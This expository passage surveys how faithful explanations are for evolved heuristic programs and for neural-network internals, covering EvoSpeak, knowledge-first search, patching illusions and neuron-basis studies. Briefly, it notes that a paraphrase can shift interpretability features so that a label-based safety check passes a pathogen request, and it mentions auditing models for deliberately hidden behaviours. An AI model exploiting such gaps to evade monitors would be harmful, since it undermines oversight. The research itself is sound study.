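In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. But AI doesn't always reduce what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 participants took a test without help. Participants given access to an assistant before the test scored higher, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain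 concepts.

### Unread code and unexplained code

In these experiments, most of what readers didn't understand was available to them. For example, the game's board has five rows and five columns, and a player wins by filling a row or a column. A student who wonders why the program counts to five can find the reason in the task description. Another hour of reading or a conversation with the assistant would also help.

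More reading would not explain why the packing rule from RAISE gives one of its terms a weight of 0.72, and no task description calls for that number. Close reading didn't give the routing experts a full explanation of their programs either. Finding the reason for a value like this takes experiments or mathematics, and even then the only reason found may be that the value scored well.

The two problems need different remedies. Slower review, quizzes and shorter programs can help with code that nobody has studied. When the reasons for evolved code aren't in its text, researchers have tried to add them in words, usually by asking a language model.

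### How to test an added explanation

A fluent explanation can be wrong, so it has to pass a test. Someone changes a constant in the program, or the data it runs on, and a reader uses the explanation to predict what will happen. The reader has to predict before seeing the result, because a flexible explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards.

The explanation should predict how the program's choices will change and how the score will change. Anyone can check the first prediction by running the code, and if it is wrong, the explanation isn't faithful.

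The explanation of the packing rule c12 can be used to predict both how the rule would perform on different items and how changing the rule would affect the packing. According to this explanation, a gap smaller than the smallest item is wasted. If the smallest item grew from 20 units to 30, the rule would therefore start to leave useless gaps of 22 to 29 units, and raising its upper threshold by about 10 should improve the packing. "The rule balances tight fits against flexibility" sounds just as reasonable, but a reader couldn't use it to work out which number to change, or in which direction.

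The explanation also has to help readers make better predictions than they could from the code alone. Balepur and colleagues' questions about altered passages would be a good model for testing this. One group of readers would get only the code, another would get the code with its explanation, and both would predict the effect of the same changes.

### Formulas translated into plain language

The packing system EoH evolves descriptions, called "thoughts", alongside its code. The thoughts help the language model come up with new programs, but the evaluator runs only the code, so a thought that misdescribes a good program doesn't lower the program's score. The backwards comment in EoH's best packing rule didn't lower that rule's score either.

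In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) instead add words before and after the search. The search uses *genetic programming*, an older method that evolves formulas by recombining and mutating their parts, without a language model. The formulas schedule jobs in a simulated factory with ten machines, where new jobs keep arriving. Each job consists of several operations, and one type of formula decides which machine gets the next operation.

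EvoSpeak first gives ChatGPT a set of formulas from earlier searches and asks it to identify what they have in common and write new ones. These become the starting population for genetic programming. After the search, ChatGPT is supposed to translate the best formula into plain language.

Xu and colleagues print an answer in which ChatGPT analysed the earlier formulas. One of them, in ordinary notation, is

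max(t, p) · [min(max(r, q + t), max(t, p)) + w + t] · max(min(max(n, t), w), p).

The letters stand for:

- **p**, the operation's processing time
- **t**, the time needed to transport the job
- **q**, the typical processing time of the job's next operation
- **r**, the number of operations the job has left
- **n**, the number of operations waiting at the machine
- **w**, the total work waiting there

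ChatGPT explained that this formula "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". A job's slack is the time it has to spare before its due date. The formula includes transport time, but neither slack nor the due date. With p = 30, t = 10, q = 20, r = 4, n = 3 and w = 50, the score is 30 · 90 · 30 = 81,000, whether the job is due in an hour or in a month. Anyone who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the formula to treat urgent jobs differently.

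Another explanation in the same answer goes wrong in a less obvious way. ChatGPT took the expression m − v, where m is how long a machine has been waiting and v is the job's weight, or importance. It explained that this expression gives priority to jobs on machines that have been idle for longer. But in a longer formula that ChatGPT also discussed, the expression occurs only inside

min((m − v) · k, 0),

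where k is always positive. Once m exceeds v, the product is positive and the minimum is zero. Weights in this factory are 1, 2 or 4, so a machine that has waited for 5 units of time and one that has waited for 500 get the same result. The explanation describes one piece of the formula and misses what the rest does to it.

Xu and colleagues said they would assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the underlying logic, but they report no test of the explanations against the rules' behaviour. They did test the new formulas that ChatGPT wrote. Searches that started from these formulas did significantly better than ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-goal settings and about equally well in the others.

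ChatGPT had evidently picked up some real knowledge of scheduling. When the goal was to get jobs through the factory quickly on average, its formulas avoided slack and due dates, which matter more for lateness. But the process had no way to reject a bad explanation, as the simulator could do with a bad formula. The new formulas also tended to be longer than randomly generated ones, which makes them harder to read.

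### Principles first, code second

*Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* gives the words a larger role, by making them the thing that evolves. In its knowledge-first search, each round works like this:

1. The language model writes a design principle in words.
2. It writes a program that follows the principle.
3. The evaluator runs the program, and the principle receives the score.
4. The language model compares a better principle with a worse one and combines them into a new one.

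A theorem in the paper describes when this should help. It measures a method's excess loss, meaning how much worse its chosen program does on new cases than the best possible program, with losses between 0 and 1. For a search that trains on n cases, the theorem gives these upper limits:

- **Code first:** √(I(program) / 2n)
- **Knowledge first:** δ + √(I(principle) / 2n)

Here I is the amount of information the search result contains about the particular training cases, and δ is the most that can be lost by replacing a program with the standard program for its principle.

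Suppose there are 64 training cases, the chosen program contains 8 units of information about them, and the chosen principle contains 2. The limit is √(8/128) = 0.25 for code first and δ + √(2/128) = δ + 0.125 for knowledge first. Knowledge first has the lower limit if δ is below 0.125.

This describes the problem with tuned thresholds quite well. A cut-off that suits the training cases exactly can contain a lot of information about them, while the principle "avoid gaps too small for any item" contains little. But if good performance depends on the exact cut-off, the principle omits a detail the program needs, and δ is large. The theorem compares only upper limits, so neither method is guaranteed to do better. It also assumes an ideal search with one fixed program per principle, whereas a language model can write many programs for the same principle.

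In the experiments, both kinds of search had the same number of evaluations and calls to the language model. The table shows how much longer the routes were than a reference solution. The reference differs between rows, so the figures can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Code first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips through 500 cities | 11.33% | 5.93% |
| Standard test trips, 500 to 999 cities | 1.43% | 0.96% |
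| The same, evaluating only half the programs | 1.41% | 0.87% |
| Deliveries to 200 customers, reusing results from a related problem | 9.17% | 6.79% |
| The same, with a misleading description of the related problem | 7.11% | 11.17% |

Skipping half the evaluations slowed progress on the training cases, but knowledge-first search then did better on the test trips. The paper suggests that fewer evaluations leave less chance to overfit the training cases, which agrees with the theorem. Knowledge-first search also did better on average outside routing, for example at finding equations that fit scientific data. A version that evolved principles and code side by side often did best.

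The last row shows the main weakness of knowledge-first search. When the description of the earlier problem was misleading, it did worse than code-first search in 10 of 12 settings with one search system and in 9 of 12 with another. A wrong principle misdirects the search before any code has run. According to the paper, problems are also likely when a principle is too coarse to capture important details or when the language model doesn't understand the problem.

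### Do the programs follow their principles?

The paper prints several winning principles next to their code, and some of the principles don't match the code. For delivery routes with a maximum duration, the language model produced five principles. The code covers short distances, customer demand and duration, but not the other two, connecting groups of customers and exploring varied routes.

For the standard delivery problem, one principle is "angular efficiency", which should favour customers who lie in compatible directions. The code computes it as

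cos(π · d / D),

where d is the distance between two customers and D is the largest distance on the map. No direction enters this formula. Two customers 10 km away get the same value even if one is straight ahead and the other is back the way the van came. A comment in the code calls the calculation an "example of an angular concept".

In a program for round trips, the principles emphasise clusters of cities, and the code penalises travel between clusters. It links cities no more than 1.5 apart into clusters. If the map's coordinates run from 0 to 1, all cities are within that distance of one another and form a single cluster. If the coordinates run into the thousands, there may be no cities that close together, and the code gives all isolated cities the same label. The penalty never applies in either case, so deleting it would not change any trips on such maps, although the principles suggest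 that clusters matter to the program's success.

A good score for a program is weak evidence for the principle it came from. The evaluator tests the code, which may succeed because of parts the principle doesn't mention, or even though some parts do nothing.

The program for the standard delivery problem also contains a part with a better reason than the one stated. The principle says that two customers should form a "structurally coherent pair" with respect to their distances from the depot. If a and b are the two customers' distances from the depot and d is the distance between them, the code computes

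(1 − (a + b)/d)² = ((a + b − d)/d)².

Two separate trips to the customers take 2a + 2b, and one shared trip takes a + d + b. The difference is a + b − d, which is the quantity in the formula. This part of the program therefore favours pairs of customers for which a shared trip saves a lot of driving compared with the distance between the two.

This explanation supports predictions that the description "structurally coherent" doesn't. For two customers who live 5 km apart and 20 km from the depot, the formula gives (35/5)² = 49. If the depot moves to 10 km from both, the value falls to (15/5)² = 9, because a shared trip now saves less. The explanation passes the first half of the test because it correctly predicts how the program's scores change. Checking the second half would require removing this factor and measuring how much longer the routes become.

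## Interpretability illusions in neural networks

Before FunSearch existed, researchers who study neural networks had found explanations that read well but were wrong. They call an explanation an *interpretability illusion* if it looks convincing on the evidence shown but fails on further evidence. The best-known examples come from language models that are old and small by today's standards, and researchers still disagree about how far those examples apply to newer models.

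A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms the list layer by layer. Each place in a list is a *neuron*, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's *activation*. A list of 768 activations is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, and the activation along it is the weighted sum of their activations. Many explanations attach a meaning to a neuron or a direction, such as "this neuron detects song titles". Such an explanation is faithful if the network uses the neuron or direction that way.

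### Examples that mislead

A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded its last layer's 768 activations for each sentence.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different kind of sentence in each collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, it responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but misleading interpretation.

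To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a random draw.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
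|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. A random direction, meaning a random mix of 768 neurons, has no special role in the network, yet its top sentences formed a pattern as often as those of a real neuron. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses the neuron to detect that pattern.

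Geography helps show how this can happen. If you rank the towns of the contiguous United States by how far east they are, the top ten are all in Maine. If you do the same for South America, they are all in Brazil. Someone who saw only the American list might think the ranking measured how typical a town is of Maine. Neighbouring towns tend to have a lot in common, so ranking them in almost any direction would produce a top ten that looks like a pattern.

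BERT's sentences are arranged in much the same way, with similar content close together and each collection in its own region. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed the separate regions by training a simple classifier, which usually identified a sentence's collection from its activations. They also compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one, but the overlap was small in both cases (0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1).

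The people looking for patterns may have imagined some of them. One person found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. But BERT does have directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. By chance alone, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would show one in all four.

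The researchers recommended testing every explanation on several data sets. More data from the same source would not have helped, because the patterns for neuron 221 came from collections of roughly 59,000 to 200,000 sentences. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, make it possible to calculate what a large sample does guarantee. They studied image networks, where a program chooses the label that best matches a neuron's activations on n test images. If the program chooses from K labels and measures the match by accuracy, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen label is worse than the best available one by at most

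2 · √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. But the guarantee applies only when new images come from the same source as the test images, so it doesn't cover the change that exposed neuron 221.

High accuracy may also be weak evidence of what a neuron does. In one case that Yan and colleagues simulated, the neuron is active on 5% of all images and the concept appears in 0.1% of all images. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. Yet fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept.

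### Interventions that mislead

Top examples show only what correlates with a neuron's activity, so researchers change the activity to find out what it causes. In *activation patching*, they run a model on one text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the replaced part seems to carry information about the location.

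The replacement can be as small as a single direction. If a and b are the activations for the two texts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

b + (v·a − v·b) · v,

where v·a is the activation of a along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose one neuron's activation differs between the two texts, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A second neuron could change the answer, but its activation is 0 for both texts. The activations for the two texts are a = (−1, 0) and b = (1, 0).

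Patching either neuron alone does nothing. But take the direction halfway between them, v = (0.71, 0.71). The activation along v is −0.71 for a and 0.71 for b, a difference of −1.41, so the patched activations are

(1, 0) − 1.41 · (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1).

The second neuron is now −1, a value it never has for these texts, and the answer changes. The patch has used a difference in the *disconnected* first neuron to switch on the *dormant* second one. A researcher who saw only the new answer would conclude that the direction carries the information.

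Large models have many dimensions where this can happen. GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, contains blocks called MLPs, each with 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs. At least three quarters of the dimensions in each block therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that some components in the model's middle layers pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use this to pick the other name. An MLP between these two groups seemed to contribute nothing important.

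The researchers then trained a direction in that MLP to have as large an effect as possible when patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. They trained another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds its output. Without a patch, GPT-2 gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1 over the wrong one. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logarithm of these odds. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model gave the wrong name better odds on average.

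| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, when it should have weakened it if the MLP really passed on the order of the names. Removing the disconnected part of the trained direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests, so the method can also find faithful directions. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there, and its effect on the answer was even stronger.

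They think the same mechanism explains a puzzle about fact editing, in which researchers slightly change a model's weights so that it outputs, for instance, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." Such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The team showed that such an edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction, so it can work through a dormant route regardless of where the fact is stored.

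### The dispute over patching

Some of the researchers who had developed the training method disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and call the results discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

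They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. Patching the third neuron from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching between the same runs along an equal mix of the first two neurons gives the values (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues regard the third neuron as the faithful explanation and the mix as the illusion.

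Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. When they patch along the second component alone, the output is only 1.8, so by this measure the faithful direction is also an illusion.

However, the result depends on scaling. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the gap larger, but rescaling actually removes the gap. With a length of 1, the patch changes the output to exactly 5, and the third neuron passes the test. The supposedly illusory mix also passes, because the output depends on only one combination of the neurons. The toy network therefore can't settle whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction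 between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in this example, and that rotating the axes would swap their roles.

The objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as finding nothing. They also show that a large reduction in preference can mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component that greatly reduces the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

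In some experiments, the team trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Another objection is that training and testing a direction on the same pair shows only that some change can produce the desired answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had different names, objects and wording from the training sentences.

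The two groups mostly agree about what happens inside GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about the order of the names. Much of the dispute is about what an explanation is for. The MLP direction is of some use for pushing the model towards a different answer, but it misleads anyone who wants to know where the model stores the order of the names.

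### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

A third approach is to replace part of a network with something simpler and study that instead. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this approach on small transformers trained for tasks with exact rules, such as matching brackets and completing code. They simplified the networks' internal states by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar states.

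The copies matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data and less well on data that required the networks to apply the rules in new situations. Sometimes the original handled the new data correctly and the copy failed. In other cases the copy did better than the original, which may be more dangerous because someone inspecting the copy would conclude that the network had learned a rule when it hadn't.

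Simplified copies have since become much more common. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A *transcoder* does something similar for the output of an MLP. Researchers label each feature, for example by summarising the inputs that activate it, then explain the original model by listing the active features.

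Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these lists stay the same when the wording changes. Using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open language models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In their opening example, a small change of wording shifts the features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so a safety check based on the labels would let a dangerous request through.

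The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. When a single word was replaced by a synonym, the average over a model's layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, or about 11 to 18 shared features out of 20. When another language model rephrased the sentence, the average fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared features.

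Tests can't rule out cases worse than the ones they find, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated limits that hold for every combination of synonyms. They call a copy δ-equivalent to the original layer if, for all inputs in the chosen range, no output number differs by more than δ. For GPT-2, δ grew so large in the later layers that the researchers doubt the features mean much. The differences they found by deliberately searching for bad cases also grew, so the increase in δ wasn't just a result of cautious calculation.

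Retraining cut the provable limit on the difference by about 90% for a sparse autoencoder in the middle of GPT-2, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain there after a paraphrase. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. When the model responds differently, a faithful list of features should change too. The unstable lists are a problem for anyone who relies on the labels, but they don't prove that the labels are wrong.

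### Many explanations for one network

An explanation can also fit all the evidence and have thousands of rivals that fit it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps, for example:

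- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and where. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 that were perfect. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logical steps. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

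One neuron can have two meanings. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.4 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.2 count as "true", but "A and B" if only activations above 0.7 do. Later neurons restrict the choice, but often still allow more than one interpretation.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two methods for computing XOR and searching the network for locations that behaved like steps in either method. They patched activations between inputs and accepted only locations where every patch had the predicted effect. This left 159 locations, including some for each method.

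When the researchers widened the network's layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the practical problem somewhat, because two explanations count as different even if one just includes an extra neuron. XOR also has only four inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off at four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people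 predict and control the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks whether interpretability methods can find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity linked to the emotions in the pictures because it ran many tests without correcting for the false positives they produce.

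The paper repeats the demonstration with an untrained BERT model whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds activations that correlate with whether a review is positive. A small classifier trained on the activations also predicts this better than chance. A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. The classifier probably succeeds because even random weights turn different words into different numbers, which preserves information about the words. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network computes or uses it.

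The remedy is a control experiment in which researchers apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and count only results that exceed those from the copy. This takes little extra work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that it eliminates some false discoveries and substantially reduces the measured effects in others.

A random copy doesn't help when a trained network really can produce the same behaviour in several ways, a situation the paper calls *overdetermination*. Removing one group of neurons may change nothing if another group can do the same job, as with the overlapping rules in the routing code. Researchers therefore need more targeted interventions.

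### A test on pretrained language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such alternatives in ordinary language models. The study started from a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. A model with 32 billion weights answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others could do the same.

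Yavuz used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights and chose 12 influential neurons for each question. Twelve neurons have only 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The main experiment used questions that needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with those from the simpler question about the film's main character, and counted a change when the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba".

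| Model | Questions | Changed by all 12 neurons | Of these, with two separate groups that each suffice | Smallest group for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. But the full group of 12 was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 questions whose answers changed, either of two groups with no neuron in common was enough to change the answer. An explanation that named only one of these groups would fit the experiment but be incomplete. For *The Lion King*, neither Llama nor Gemma had such a pair, because 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of seven or eight.

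Alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead and for 4 of the 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the neurons.

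A separate experiment shows how a standard control can mislead. The smallest model had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also held on new questions. These results suggested that the selected neurons were involved in knowledge of capitals.

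But when Yavuz gave the neurons the activations they had for other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Removing certain neurons can break the answers when removing random ones doesn't, even if those neurons don't determine which capital the model names. To show that they do, one has to swap in their activations from another question and see whether the answer changes.

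### The case for understandable neurons

Recent work on single neurons is more encouraging. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the usual reason for not studying them. Researchers had long known of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, *superposition*, was that networks have too few neurons for all their concepts, so they pack unrelated ones together. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate these concepts.

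In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the early evidence was misread and that design flaws in the image network caused much of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with an improved design and the same size and training data. Cammarata extends the argument to language models but describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

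Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The explanations that Ladner and Althoff tested can be unfaithful because they rely on a simplified copy of the model, which may differ from the original. Explanations in terms of neurons avoid this problem because neurons are part of the model itself.

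Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step of a language model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at a time, a person might be able to examine them all.

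*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that single-model test with 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. A full explanation of one predicted word would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron were easy to understand.

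In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) respond to the problem with neuron 221. Working in a programme run by Anthropic, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. From the inputs alone, it appears to have two unrelated functions, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The word is relevant to the first question because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

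They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against the idea that neurons hopelessly mix concepts. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

The new results don't show that the old explanation of neuron 221 was right. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the numbers that BERT's last layer outputs to summarize a sentence, whereas the recent studies examine the neurons inside MLPs. Researchers call both "neurons", but one kind can be easy to interpret even if the other isn't. The recent studies also use better methods, including switching neurons off and testing whether a description predicts when a neuron will be active.

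The choice of data still matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that people originally wanted interpretability so they could anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not do so on unusual text, which was the weakness of the explanations for BERT.

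One way to judge the new explanations is to see whether people can use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. These explanations support successful predictions and interventions, unlike the reading of neuron 221 as a song detector.

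A model's answer can have several explanations even when each neuron is understandable. In their first paper, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can make sense of each one. But if a model recalls a fact by several routes, no single group of neurons explains the answer, and an experiment that stops at the first sufficient group will miss the others.

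## Where the comparison between code and neural networks holds

People misread evolved programs and neural networks in some of the same ways, such as by treating a pattern from a single data set as general. Neuron 221 in BERT looked like a song detector to anyone who checked only questions from Quora, and a packing rule that beats BestFit on one distribution of item sizes can do much worse than it on another. Testing on more data sets helps only if they cover the cases that matter. Liu and colleagues tested a packing rule from MoH, a system that trains on several distributions at once. On five new distributions, the rule used on average 13.0% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.6% for BestFit, with 1,000 items and bins of 400 units.

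People also accept plausible explanations without testing them. ChatGPT explained a factory formula in terms of slack, which the formula doesn't contain. People found patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in BERT as often as they did for real neurons.

In both code and neural networks, redundancy can hide what a part contributes. Deleting a single ordering rule from the routing code often made no detectable difference, and either of two separate groups of neurons could be enough to change a language model's answer.

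Different mechanisms can also produce the same score. A rule with two thresholds packs as well as c14, and a tiny network that computed XOR contained 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. The parallel is looser here because the 85 circuits are competing explanations of a single network, while c14 and its replacement are two programs that each work in one definite way.

### What a line of code settles

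A name in a program can be as wrong as a label on a neuron, but a reader can check it against the code. The packing rule from RAISE is a good example. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, its `tightness` is s/b. The term that the code calls `mid_sliver_penalty`, which is really a bonus, is

e^(−8(b − s)/b) = e^(−8(1 − s/b)).

So the bonus depends only on tightness and rises with it. Two other terms reward bins with little free space and exact fits. These four terms all favour the tightest bin, as BestFit does. The rule can differ from BestFit only through `robustness`, which depends on how many more items, each 60% as large as the current one, would fit in the remaining gap. With `robustness` set to zero, the rule would be BestFit, so any advantage over BestFit must come from how the rule scores room for later items.

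The bonus for exact fits can't explain why the rule beats BestFit, because BestFit also takes every exact fit. Liu and colleagues include this bonus among five design choices that they say jointly explain why the rule works on many distributions.

A reader can't check a label such as "detects song titles" this way, because it is a hypothesis about how a network uses a number, and testing it takes experiments. Mistakes about networks are therefore usually about *what* the network computes. With code, a reader can settle that question by working through the lines or running them, so mistakes are more often about *why* the computation succeeds. For example, algebra doesn't show why 60% should be a better choice than 50% in the RAISE rule.

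### Editing a program until its pattern is visible

People can also make exact changes to code and see what happens. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to find inputs on which well-known heuristics do badly. Some of the evolved programs had a recognisable structure, while others relied on hard-coded constants and gave the researchers little insight. The researchers simplified the promising programs after deleting anything that didn't affect the score.

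One target was BestFit, with the items arriving in random order. FunSearch found a list of 14 items in four sizes for which BestFit uses, on average, 1.497 times as many bins as necessary. The researchers simplified the pattern to two sizes, for example six items that each fill a sixth of a bin and seven that each fill a seventh.

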